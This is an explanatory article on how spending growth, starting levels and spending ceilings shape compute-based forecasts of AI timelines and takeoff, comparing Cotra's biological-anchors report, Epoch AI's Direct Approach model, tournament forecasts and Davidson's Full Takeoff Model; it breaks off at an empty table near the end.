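# Spending growth and spending ceilings in quantitative models of AI timelines and takeoff

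## How spending enters a compute-based forecast

Quantitative models of advanced AI usually forecast either a timeline or a takeoff. A timeline forecast gives the date by which AI will reach some level of ability, such as being able to do almost all the intellectual work that people do for pay. A takeoff forecast gives the time, in months or years, between AI with large economic effects and AI that transforms the economy. Many of these models base their forecasts on computing power. AI systems have grown more capable as developers have put more computation into training, the long calculation that fits a system's internal parameters to data. The models assume that some quantity of training computation would be enough to reach the level of ability in question. They measure this quantity in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers.

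The best-known compute-based model is the biological-anchors report, which Ajeya Cotra released as a draft in 2020. A guide by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, splits Cotra's question into how much computation it would take to train a transformative system with the algorithms of 2020, and in which year a developer could afford that much. Cotra estimates the amount of computation by analogy with the human brain and its evolution. The year depends on how fast algorithms improve, how fast computation gets cheaper, and how much somebody will pay for it at a given date. Forecasters call this last factor willingness to spend.

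A compute-based forecast needs a budget to convert a FLOP requirement into a date. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the cost of a training run by dividing its FLOP by the number a chip performs in an hour and multiplying by the chip's hourly rent. An Nvidia H800 has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second. If it reaches a quarter of that peak in practice and rents for $2 an hour, both within the ranges the paper uses, a dollar buys about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then costs roughly $225 million, and a run of 10³⁰ FLOP about $2.2 trillion. If better chips and algorithms together cut that cost tenfold every four years, a developer with $220 billion could afford the larger run in four years, and a developer with $22 billion could afford it in eight.

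### The identity

To put money, hardware and algorithms on one scale, forecasters use effective compute, which is physical training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, writes it as a product:

**effective compute of the largest run = dollars spent on the run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency**

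The largest training run is the most expensive computation that anyone uses to train one AI model at a given date. Algorithmic efficiency is relative to a base year, which is 2020 for Davidson. If later algorithms reach the same abilities with half the FLOP, efficiency is 2, and each physical FLOP counts as two. The forecast model that Epoch AI built on its "Direct Approach" has the same structure. It calculates "physical FLOP" from investment and hardware price-performance, then adjusts the result for algorithmic progress.

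Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example in which spending on the run grows at 30%, FLOP per dollar at 40% and algorithmic efficiency at 40%, so effective compute grows at 110%. A millionfold increase then takes about 13 years, since ln(1,000,000) / 1.1 ≈ 12.6. If spending stayed flat in the same example, effective compute would grow at 80% and the same increase would take about 17 years.

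The factors in the identity are not independent. A rush to buy chips raises their price, so dollars rise while FLOP per dollar falls. The *Takeoff speeds report* avoids this by treating "dollars" as something like the number of chips and "FLOP per dollar" as FLOP per chip, which leaves out the price rise. Some AI spending also goes to research that improves chips and algorithms. This spending is not counted in the dollar term, and instead raises FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency.

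### Rates, yearly factors and doubling times

Growth rates can be added only if they are instantaneous rates, not yearly percentages. If two factors each rise by 50% in a year, their product rises by 125%, not 100%. A quantity growing continuously at an instantaneous rate g per year is multiplied by e^g each year, doubles every ln 2 / g years (about 0.69 / g), and grows by g / 2.3 orders of magnitude per year.

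Three rates from the *Takeoff speeds report* show how much the units can differ. The report converts a doubling every 2.5 years into a growth rate of 28%, and it puts the growth of worldwide spending on AI computation at 22%. For the largest run, it adds 75% to that 22% because a growing share of the world's computation goes into that run, which gives 97%.

| Instantaneous rate | Factor in one year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
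|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 1.25 | 3.2 years | 10.5 years |
| 28% | 1.32 | 2.5 years | 8.2 years |
| 97% | 2.64 | 8.6 months | 2.4 years |

The difference between an instantaneous rate and an ordinary yearly percentage matters little at 22% but a great deal at 97%. A reader who takes 97% as ordinary yearly growth will think that spending nearly doubles each year and reaches 30 times its starting level after five years, when the correct figure is 128 times.

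Specialists also make mistakes with these units. Davidson's summary says in one sentence that the largest run's share grows about threefold a year and that it grows at a rate of 72%. A continuous rate of 72% multiplies the share by only 2.05 a year, and a threefold rise needs a rate of 110%. The full report contains both a 110% estimate and the 75% used in its total, so the mismatch probably comes from two versions of the same guess.

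### Starting level, growth rate and ceiling

A simple spending path needs three inputs: a starting level, a growth rate and a spending ceiling. Spending starts at the cost of the largest training run in the first year of the forecast and rises at the growth rate until it reaches the ceiling, which is usually a share of GDP. After that, it grows no faster than the economy.

Spending that grows exponentially must eventually hit a ceiling. A budget of $1 billion that doubled every year would exceed the whole output of the United States within fifteen years. It is much less clear where a forecast should set the ceiling. One option is a share of GDP, but companies could run short of cash first. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026,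 at a level far too low to strain the world economy. After that, further growth depends on money from lenders and shareholders, or on faster revenue growth.

In a hypothetical spending path, the largest training run costs $1 billion at first, and that cost doubles every year. The economy's annual output starts at $20 trillion and grows by 3% a year. The spending ceiling is 0.5% of that output, which is $100 billion at the start.

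| Year | Path without a ceiling | Ceiling | Spending in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1bn | $100bn | $1bn |
| 2 | $4bn | $106bn | $4bn |
| 4 | $16bn | $113bn | $16bn |
| 6 | $64bn | $119bn | $64bn |
| 7 | $128bn | $123bn | $123bn |
| 8 | $256bn | $127bn | $127bn |
| 10 | $1,024bn | $134bn | $134bn |

With the ceiling, spending growth slows to 3% a year just before year 7. If FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each grow at an instantaneous rate of 30%, effective compute grows at 129% before the slowdown and at 63% after it. A system that needs a million times the initial effective compute would arrive after 14.6 years with the ceiling, compared with 10.7 years without it.

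What happens when the inputs change is less obvious. Suppose spending doubles only every two years. It then meets the ceiling after 14.5 years, and the system still arrives after 14.6, exactly as before. Once spending has reached the ceiling, it equals the ceiling whatever route it took, so neither the starting level nor the growth rate has any further effect on the date. Doubling the ceiling to 1% of output, on the other hand, brings the date forward by about a year. For a target that falls before the bend the situation reverses: the starting level and the growth rate fix the date, and the ceiling could be ten times higher without moving it. So a dispute about ceilings matters only if the required computation is large enough for the path to get there. (This clean division holds for paths fixed in advance. If AI itself speeds up research or earns the money for the next run, early spending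 leaves a lasting mark.)

### What the spending figure covers

The dollar term in the identity is the cost of one training run. Most published figures for AI spending cover more than that, so a forecaster who uses one of them for this term sets the starting level too high.

Final training runs are a small part of even a company's research budget. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. They also estimate that final runs made up 22.6% of spending on research computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies. These are rough estimates from only three companies. They also measure shares of spending, and final runs probably account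 for a larger share of the actual FLOP because they tend to keep chips busier than experiments do. Each percentage covers all of a company's final runs in a period, so the largest single run cost less than these shares suggest.

A company's yearly compute bill also includes inference, the running of finished models for customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, an annual rate of $40 billion. If final runs still take about a tenth of research computing, a forecast that used this annual rate as the cost of Anthropic's largest run would start at least ten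 times too high. A tenfold error in the starting level equals 2.4 years of spending growth at a rate of 97% and more than eight years at 28%.

Capital spending is larger still. The big cloud companies spent $156.1 billion on capital projects in the first quarter of 2026 and were on trend for $770 billion over the year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI puts capital expenditure for AI as a whole at close to $1 trillion a year, and thinks most of the world's AI computing probably does not go to frontier developers. Capital spending buys buildings and chips that last for years, while an AI developer's compute bill is largely rent for such chips, so adding the two would count much of the same hardware twice.

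Finally, the stock of chips is the hardware in place at a given moment, not an amount of money per year. A training run occupies part of that stock for a limited time. In the *Takeoff speeds report*'s arithmetic, a run that took 30% of the world's computing for four months would use 10% of what the stock can do in a year. The stock also responds late to changes in production. Suppose that chips never wear out and that production has long grown at a rate of 20%, so that the stock grows at 20% too. If the growth of production then jumps to 60%, one year later the stock is growing at only 29%, and after three years at 45%. A model that equates yearly chip purchases with available computing power leaves out this delay.

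A spending ceiling expressed as a percentage of GDP depends on whose GDP is used. In its estimate of how large a US "AI Manhattan project" could get, Epoch AI equates 0.4% of US GDP with about $122 billion, which makes 1% about $305 billion. Gross world product (GWP), the world economy's yearly output, is about four times US GDP, so 1% of GWP is about $1.2 trillion. The biological-anchors report caps the largest run at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, and the *Takeoff speeds report* gives the same cap as 0.25% of GWP. Confusing the two bases would shift the ceiling by a factor of four, or about five years of spending growth at 28% a year.

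The dollar value of a given share of GDP changes over time. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts 1% of US GDP at $233 billion, the value for 2021. Part of the difference from $305 billion is real growth and part is inflation, so comparing a ceiling in constant dollars with a company's reported spending requires adjusting for inflation.

### Four ways to set the path

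Modellers can supply spending as an input (exogenous) or have the model calculate it from its own state (endogenous). The biological-anchors report fixes the whole spending path in advance, with steady growth up to a ceiling. In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, spending accelerates at a trigger called the "wake-up", when investors and governments recognise AI's economic potential. GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI, optimises investment internally. That investment pays for computing that automates work, which raises the output available for further investment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, projects computing outside its timelines models, as in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, and uses the result as an input.

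## The biological-anchors report: steady growth up to 1% of GDP

In Cotra's report, spending on the largest training run is $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every 2.5 years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. After that, it grows with that economy at 3% a year. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) quotes the passages in which Cotra derives these numbers and compares the numbers with predictions from a forecasting tournament.

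Cotra wrote the report in 2020, but its spending path begins in 2025. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, she expected training runs to grow very fast for the first five years and more slowly after that. The $1 billion therefore includes a forecast of growth from 2020 to 2025.

### A $1 billion run in 2025

Cotra took AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, as a reference point. Training it took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly $1 million at her prices. She guessed that some company had already trained an unreleased model two to eight times larger, perhaps a language model behind Google Assistant or Google Translate. Her forecast includes such unpublished runs, so its spending figures should be higher than those for published models alone. She thought it quite likely that somebody would complete a training run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020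 and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021.

Spending on the largest run had to double about every six months to grow from $1 million to $1 billion in the five years to 2025. Cotra considered this rate consistent with recent growth and with the resources of companies such as Google. She also expected enthusiasm to raise spending substantially without much revenue, and thought several companies would pay for runs of a few hundred million dollars if they only had to show promising research results or very modest commercial value. Those amounts are below $1 billion, and her conservative forecast for 2025 was $300 million.

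### $100 billion by 2040

For the years after 2025, Cotra asks how much money a company could raise if it had already paid for a $1 billion training run and might now be able to train a transformative model. Such a model would have effects as large as those of the Industrial Revolution.

At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon more than $50 billion each. Large technology companies were worth about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. Cotra thought such a company could perhaps borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for a project of this kind, which would add $100 billion to $500 billion. She also expected these companies to grow as a share of the economy if AI kept progressing. She concluded that one of them could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a single project by about 2040.

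Cotra estimated that salaries, data and smaller experiments could make such a project cost two to ten times as much as the final run alone. This left about $100 billion for the run itself.

Cash of $50 billion to $100 billion and loans of $100 billion to $500 billion add up to $150 billion to $600 billion. Dividing by the ratio, which ranges from two to ten, gives $15 billion to $300 billion for the final run, before accounting for any growth of the companies. Starting from $1 billion in 2025, spending would have to double every 3.8 years to reach the low end and every 1.8 years to reach the high end.

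A company that sees a transformative model within reach will pay far more for a training run than one that doubts whether larger models will earn anything. Cotra asks when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, so it makes sense for her to assume a strong incentive to spend in that year. But her spending path also covers every earlier year, when the incentive may be much weaker. If it is, the path is closer to an upper estimate than to a prediction of what companies will spend.

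### Two years or two and a half

Cotra describes the growth from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 as a doubling time of "about two years". Epoch AI's guide, on which Cotra provided detailed feedback, gives the same figure. Hadshar lists Cotra's input as 2.5 years and reports that Cotra reviewed the comparison and agreed that it made sense to treat this as the doubling time from 2025 onwards. The best-guess setting is therefore 2.5 years.

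Part of the difference is rounding. A hundredfold increase is 6.64 doublings, which over 15 years means one doubling every 2.26 years, about halfway between the two figures. A two-year doubling time overshoots the target, giving $181 billion in 2040, while a 2.5-year doubling time gives $64 billion. The rest of the difference probably comes from Cotra's expectation that growth would slow. In Hadshar's account, the doubling time starts at two years and then lengthens until spending grows no faster than GDP, so the average doubling time over the whole period has to be longer than two years.

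One public copy of Cotra's spreadsheet has a two-year doubling, but its other settings suggest that it is a template for users to fill in rather than her forecast. Cotra has six hypotheses, or "anchors", for how much computation a transformative model needs, ranging from the computation of one human lifetime to that of all evolution. Her best guess gives them weights between 5% and 30% and reserves 10% for the possibility that all six are too low. This copy gives all six the same weight and reserves nothing for that possibility.

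### The 1% ceiling and its precedents

Cotra assumed that a single training run could cost at most about 1% of the GDP of the largest country, a ceiling she based on two American megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme cost about 3.6% of one year's GDP over its four peak years. Once spending reached the ceiling, she expected it to grow at the same rate as that country's economy. She set this rate at 3% a year because the United States has averaged similar growth over recent decades.

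How cautious this ceiling is depends on what it is compared with. The Manhattan Project cost an average of 0.34% of GDP a year and Apollo 0.9%, so a run that cost 1% of GDP within a single year would take a larger yearly share than either. Using Cotra's ratio of two to ten between the cost of a whole project and the cost of its final run, a project whose final run cost 1% of GDP would cost 2% to 10% of a year's GDP in total. The bottom of that range falls between the total costs of Manhattan and Apollo, and most of it lies above both.

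The precedents also show what a government will pay in a war or a superpower contest, whereas Cotra bases her growth rate on what a company can borrow. Her $100 billion in 2040 is only about a quarter of the ceiling for that year. For spending to reach the ceiling, AI companies would have to become much larger than those of 2019, or governments would have to contribute. Epoch AI uses the same two projects to estimate how large an "AI Manhattan project" could get, but its estimate assumes a state-initiated project and covers total investment in computing rather than the cost of one training run.

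There is an argument for a higher ceiling, too. A company that sells all over the world can draw on the world economy, so the ceiling could be 1% of gross world product instead, four times as much. Against this, it is harder to coordinate a vast project across many countries than within one, so a forecaster who switched to world output might reasonably choose a smaller percentage. (Davidson's own model has a higher ceiling than Cotra's.)

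### When the ceiling binds

US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020. With growth of 3% a year it reaches $24.3 trillion in 2025, which puts the ceiling for that year at $243 billion. Spending starts at $1 billion and reaches the ceiling after t years, where

**2^(t / 2.5) = 243 × 1.03^t**

Taking logarithms gives t = ln 243 / (ln 2 / 2.5 − ln 1.03) = 5.49 / 0.248, or about 22 years. Spending therefore reaches the ceiling in 2047, at roughly $470 billion. If spending doubles every two years instead, it reaches the ceiling in 2042, at about $405 billion.

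| Year | Ceiling (1% of US GDP) | 2.5-year doubling | 2-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $243bn | $1bn | $1bn |
| 2030 | $282bn | $4bn | $5.7bn |
| 2035 | $327bn | $16bn | $32bn |
| 2040 | $379bn | $64bn | $181bn |
| 2045 | $440bn | $256bn | $440bn |
| 2050 | $510bn | $510bn | $510bn |

Until 2047, spending contributes as much to the growth of effective compute as hardware does, because Cotra also has the price of computation halving every 2.5 years. Each multiplies the affordable computation by about 470 between 2025 and 2047. After that, spending grows only 3% a year, and almost all further growth in effective compute comes from cheaper chips and better algorithms.

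With Cotra's best-guess inputs, the chance that a developer can afford a transformative model by 2050 is about 46%. More than half of her probability therefore falls on amounts of computation that are too expensive to afford by then, and the spending ceiling affects when those amounts become affordable.

### The 2022 revision

In August 2022, Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, but higher spending was not among the reasons. In a remark that Hadshar quotes, Cotra says a billion-dollar training run by 2025 seemed "a little less likely" than when she wrote the report, because a market downturn had hit technology companies especially hard. Hadshar's comparison uses Cotra's revised hardware figure but still lists $1 billion for the largest run, so the update made Cotra less confident in the starting level of spending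 without changing the figure.

The hardware figure changed far more. Cotra had priced computation by the rental cost of Nvidia's V100 chip, which was already being phased out in 2020. The newer A100 delivered two to three times as much computation per dollar, and large companies paid only a third to a half of the public rental price. Developers had also learned to use about half of a chip's peak speed, up from a third. Together these corrections raised her estimate for 2025 from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, a factor of 9.5.

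Because the factors in the identity multiply, this has the same effect as raising spending on the 2025 run from $1 billion to $9.5 billion at the old prices. Even Cotra's conservative $300 million would buy almost three times as much computation at the new price as $1 billion did at the old one, so the correction mattered far more than her doubt about the $1 billion run.

### The tournament's rival inputs

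The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts on various catastrophic risks. One question asked how much would be spent on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the questions that bear on Cotra's model.

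The superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million, and their medians for 2024 and 2050 imply a doubling every 8.4 years. On that path the largest run of 2050 costs about $300 million. Cotra's path has by then reached its ceiling, at $510 billion, which is 1,700 times as much. After 2047 the superforecasters' path grows faster than Cotra's, at 8.6% a year compared with 3%, but it would still not reach Cotra's ceiling before 2150.

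The gap comes largely from differences in method. Many participants estimated the cost of current runs and applied a modest multiplier. Those with higher forecasts used roughly Cotra's approach. They looked at company budgets and the GDP shares of earlier megaprojects, and expected spending to climb quickly towards those levels.

Participants gave several reasons for low estimates. Training costs seemed to have been stuck at around $10 million for a few years, and companies such as Meta and Google were cutting costs. Cheaper chips, pre-trained models and better algorithms might offset the growth in model size. Some teams expected a shortage of training text, which would make larger language models pointless for a while. Others thought that AI systems might become modular, so that each experiment stays small even as total spending rises. One team wondered whether researchers had merely been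 showing off and companies would soon "come to their senses". Participants also gave reasons for higher estimates, including competition between rich companies, a possible national or international megaproject, and the chance that AI would accelerate the economy so much that present limits on spending would no longer apply.

Hadshar put the superforecasters' numbers into Cotra's model but kept Cotra's distribution of training requirements. In the table, the "most aggressive" row combines the extreme percentiles for cheap hardware, high spending and fast algorithmic progress, and the "most conservative" row combines the opposite extremes.

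| Inputs | Affordable by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | about 2050 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

A median of 2090 is forty years later than Cotra's. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a review of forecasts that drew on her report, states that she also reached a median of 2090 with her conservative settings.

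Spending accounts for only part of the forty-year difference. The superforecasters expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years, while Cotra expected 2.5. They were more optimistic than she was about algorithms, expecting the computation required to halve every 1.6 years rather than every 2 to 3.5, though their question concerned one narrow task, image classification. Hadshar concludes that the doubling time of spending drives more of the difference than any other input that the tournament forecast.

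The tournament's experts gave inputs about an order of magnitude closer to Cotra's, but their medians led to similar dates. The exception was their most aggressive inputs, which gave a 51% chance by 2050, slightly above Cotra's result.

In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which the world economy exceeds any earlier year by more than 15%, was 3.75%. Cotra's model gives about 35% by 2070 when it uses their inputs, so 2090 is not their own forecast. Most of them would presumably have rejected her training requirements, or the whole approach.

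Putting the low spending forecast into a model with Cotra's requirements combines two views that few people hold together. Someone who thinks transformative AI is very unlikely before 2070 has little reason to expect enormous training runs, so they would forecast low spending. If they accepted Cotra's requirements, they would probably expect companies to spend more as the goal came closer. The test shows how much the result depends on the spending input, but 2090 is a weak alternative to 2050 as a forecast.

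### How the starting levels fared

The tournament's figure was the first to prove wrong. Epoch AI later estimated that the largest training run of 2023 would cost $61 million, well above the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024. Participants could change their forecasts until 31 October 2022, by which time OpenAI had trained GPT-4 but not released it. Hadshar found the underestimate striking because the superforecasters had made their predictions after Cotra and for an earlier date. She left open whether Cotra or the superforecasters would prove closer on the starting level, because Epoch AI's estimates were still less than a tenth of $1 billion.

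The tournament's question also covered unreleased runs, but the participants did not discuss them. If the largest unreleased run costs two to eight times as much as the largest known one, as Cotra believed, the superforecasters' figure rises from $35 million to between $70 million and $280 million. The top of that range approaches her conservative forecast.

Spending has since moved towards Cotra's number. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent roughly $500 million on final training runs in 2024, spread across several released models. If the largest run took half of that, it cost $250 million, which is seven times the superforecasters' median and a quarter of Cotra's $1 billion for 2025. Measured by ratio, Cotra's figure is closer than the superforecasters' median to any cost above $187 million. So Cotra's forecast was probably too high for 2025, but by a smaller factor than the tournament's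 was too low for 2024.

Cotra's best guess is that the cost of the largest training run rises by only 32% a year from 2025. OpenAI planned to triple its computing budget in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* also reports an internal OpenAI forecast that its data-centre capacity would grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to a "low double-digit" figure in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity grows 2.5-fold a year. These figures cover all of OpenAI's computing, not only training runs. If OpenAI divides its $50 billion for 2026 between research and customers as Anthropic did in 2025, and a tenth of the research share goes to final training runs, those runs would cost about $3 billion. Cotra's path reaches that sum in 2029 and the superforecasters' path in 2078.

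*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, is less critical of Cotra on this point. It describes her and Davidson as "pretty close" on willingness to spend and on the price of computation, and attributes her late date to underestimating algorithmic progress, which she expected to be about 30% a year but was actually about 200%. It reports that the two forecasters expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, while it actually grew by a factor of 10.7. On these numbers, actual growth was about 3 times what they expected, with algorithms contributing a factor of 2.3 and everything else combined multiplying that by 1.3.

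However, the 3.6 is hard to reconcile with Cotra's settings for the years after 2025. If spending grows and hardware improves by 32% a year each, her range for algorithms brings the combined factor to only 2.1 to 2.5. The favourable verdict fits the rapid growth she expected up to 2025 and the level spending had reached by then, but so far it does not fit the slow growth she assumed afterwards. Her estimate of algorithmic progress was still probably the larger error.

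### The Direct Approach model

Epoch AI's interactive model, first released in 2023, has the same kind of spending path as Cotra's but different training requirements, which are based on the "Direct Approach". The "Direct Approach" extrapolates scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction errors shrink as developers add computation, to estimate how much computation a model would need before human judges could no longer easily tell its scientific writing from an expert's. Epoch AI treats this estimate as a soft upper bound and adjusts it downwards. The other main difference is that most inputs are ranges. Epoch AI's model draws a value from each, calculates a date and repeats this many times.

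Spending starts at $61 million in 2023, an estimate Epoch AI derived from its tentative guess at GPT-4's cost. It then grows by 146% to 246% a year, which Epoch AI gives as an 80% interval. At the middle of the interval, spending nearly triples each year.

The first version used a much lower rate, 34% to 91% a year, based on the trend for the largest training runs. In October 2023 Epoch AI switched to the trend for all significant runs in its dataset, which it considered a sounder basis. The choice is debatable, since the model concerns the largest run and spending on large-scale runs had grown more slowly, by between 26% and 151% a year from 2015 to 2022. Spending since then favours the higher rate. Starting from $61 million in 2023, the old central rate of 63% gives about $100 million in 2024 and $260 million in 2026. The new rate gives $180 million and $1.6 billion for the same years,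 which is much more consistent with OpenAI's budgets.

Before Epoch AI made this change, Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* repeated her exercise with the tournament's numbers. Spending growth of 6.4% to 11% a year, a starting level of $35 million and slower algorithmic progress moved the median date from 2036 to 2065. The experts' inputs gave 2052. Spending growth was again the biggest driver of the difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The intervals are not strictly comparable, because the tournament's run from the 5th to the 95th percentile and Epoch AI's cover only 80%. That can't account for much of the gap in growth rates, which has widened since Epoch AI switched to 146% to 246%. With the updated inputs, which also include faster algorithmic progress, Epoch AI's median is 2029.

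Epoch AI's model caps the cost of the largest run at a share of gross world product (GWP), because a naive extrapolation would eventually produce runs that cost several times GWP. The 80% interval for that share is 0.0137% to 1.46%. GWP grows at a central rate of 1.9% a year in the model, a figure Epoch AI took from an OECD projection for 2060.

Spending does not hit this limit abruptly, as it does in Cotra's model. If S is what spending would be without a ceiling and L is the ceiling, the model uses

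**spending = L × (1 − e^(−S / L))**

When S is a tenth of L, spending is 5% below its unlimited path. When S equals L, spending is at 63% of the ceiling, and when S is three times L, it is at 95%. S nearly triples every year, so moving from the first of these points to the last takes about three years.

Epoch AI calls its range for the spending ceiling tentative and does not cite megaprojects or company balance sheets to support it. The middle of the range is about 0.14% of GWP, or $165 billion in 2023, a little over half of Cotra's ceiling of 1% of US GDP. The low end is about one eighteenth of her ceiling, and the high end is almost six times her ceiling. At the central growth rate, spending would reach the low end in 2028 and the high end in 2032 or 2033, so a hundredfold difference in the ceiling changes when growth slows by less than five years.

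## Davidson's Full Takeoff Model: spending that accelerates after a wake-up

In Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model, spending accelerates once AI can do enough of the work people are paid to do, and afterwards it also rises with the economic output that AI adds. In Cotra's model and the Direct Approach model, AI has no effect on how fast spending grows. Davidson built the model at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations, according to its paper *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

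Davidson starts from Cotra's estimates of training requirements but asks how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate 100%. He weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. His best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, it would take 10³⁶ FLOP to train AI that can do all of these tasks, which he calls AGI (artificial general intelligence), and 10³² FLOP to train AI that can do 20% of them. He calls the difference between these two requirements, here 4 orders of magnitude, the effective FLOP gap.

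At each time step, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and converts it into the share of tasks that AI can do. That share affects the output of three activities, which the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists as hardware research, software research, and the production of goods and services. Their output then determines the capital, computing and automation available at the next step.

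### What triggers the wake-up

Davidson's best guess is that the wake-up happens when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. AI can readily automate a task if employers would profit from rearranging their work so that AI could do it, and could finish the change within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does the task now.

Davidson puts world output at about $100 trillion a year and labour's share at half, so automating 1% of cognitive tasks is worth about $500 billion a year and automating 6% about $3 trillion. Valuations of the AI market in 2023 ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, so he infers that AI could not yet readily automate even 1% of tasks.

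Davidson argues that spending will accelerate because people were spending very little on AI compared with what it could earn. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he estimates that systems short of AGI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output, and probably hundreds of trillions. At the time, sales of AI chips came to about $20 billion a year, and the whole semiconductor industry took in $550 billion. He expects governments, militaries and the heads of large technology companies to notice the difference. They would notice at the latest when AI earned such sums, but he thinks impressive demonstrations would probably convince them sooner.

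However, the trigger in the model is what AI can do, not how much revenue it earns. If AI could do 6% of the world's cognitive work but employers had barely begun to use it, spending in the model would still accelerate at once. Real investors might wait for paying customers, or they might invest much earlier because they believe in systems that nobody has built yet. Davidson also expects the share of tasks that AI can perform to be difficult to measure in practice, which makes it hard to tell whether AI has passed 6%.

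### Growth before and after

The wake-up affects spending on computing and on research. The table gives instantaneous rates.

| Input | Before the wake-up | After the wake-up |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide spending on FLOP | about 20% until 2030 | 22% |
| Largest run's share of world FLOP | about 55% until 2030, then constant | 75%, until the share reaches its limit |
| Hardware research spending | about 4% | 17% |
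| Software research spending | about 20% | 25% |

The first two figures in the "before" column follow from projections in the *Takeoff speeds report*. Davidson expects the cost of the largest run to rise from about $10 million in 2022, the estimated cost of Google's language model PaLM, to about $4 billion in 2030, which matches Cotra's path. A 400-fold increase in eight years is a growth rate of 75%. Over the same period, he expects worldwide spending on suitable chips to grow fivefold, or 20% a year. The remaining 55 percentage points come from growth in the largest run's share of that spending. The model holds that share constant from 2030 until the wake-up.

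The wake-up therefore accelerates spending on the largest run more if it comes later. In 2028 it would raise the growth rate from 75% to 97%, and in 2035 from about 20% to 97%. Worldwide spending hardly speeds up in either case. Nearly all the acceleration comes from developers putting a larger share of the world's chips into a single run, which they can do only until that share reaches its limit.

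### World spending and the share of one run

The model splits the dollar term of the identity into two parts:

**dollars on the largest run = dollars on FLOP worldwide × share of world FLOP in the largest run**

After the wake-up these grow at 22% and 75%, which gives the total of 97% until the share reaches its limit.

The *Takeoff speeds report* gives two growth rates for the share, 75% and 110%, and 75% fits Davidson's other calculations better. The 110% rate comes from a guess that developers could raise the share tenfold every two years or so. A note in Davidson's summary allows three years for each OOM of growth in the share, which implies 77%. He also has effective compute growing at about 0.7 OOMs a year just after the wake-up. If worldwide spending grows at 22%, hardware at about 23% and algorithms at 31%, effective compute grows by 0.66 OOMs a year with a 75% rate for the share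 and by 0.81 with a 110% rate.

Both rates are mostly guesswork. Davidson estimates that the fraction of AI chips used in the largest training run grew at about 150% a year from 2012 to 2018. He starts with the 210% annual growth in training computation and subtracts 30% for cheaper FLOP and another 30% for growth in the number of chips. He expects slower growth from now on because developers would have to spread a run efficiently over far more chips. He can imagine the fraction growing a hundredfold within a year if developers tried hard enough, or taking four years to grow tenfold.

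Neither rate includes extra growth in the world economy. If AI raises GDP growth from 3% to 7%, spending on the largest run also grows 4 percentage points faster. Spending is therefore partly exogenous and partly endogenous, because Davidson sets how fast the share of output spent on AI computing grows, and the model calculates the output.

### Why chip production sets the pace

Cotra asks how much a developer would pay. Davidson expects this to matter little after the wake-up, because buyers would want more chips than the industry could make. A government or company that expected trillions of dollars in return would gladly double its order, but chip factories take years to build, so the extra money would mostly raise chip prices.

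The 22% therefore measures growth in chips, and a developer's spending could grow faster. The estimate also depends on demand staying ahead of production. If investors wanted to increase their orders by only 10% a year, factories would have no reason to expand by 22%, even if they could.

Davidson looked for industries that had expanded under strong demand. The table, drawn from the *Takeoff speeds report*, shows the growth rates he found and the range he took from each. TSMC is the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and many other designers.

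| Evidence | Growth rate | Davidson's range |
|---|---|---|
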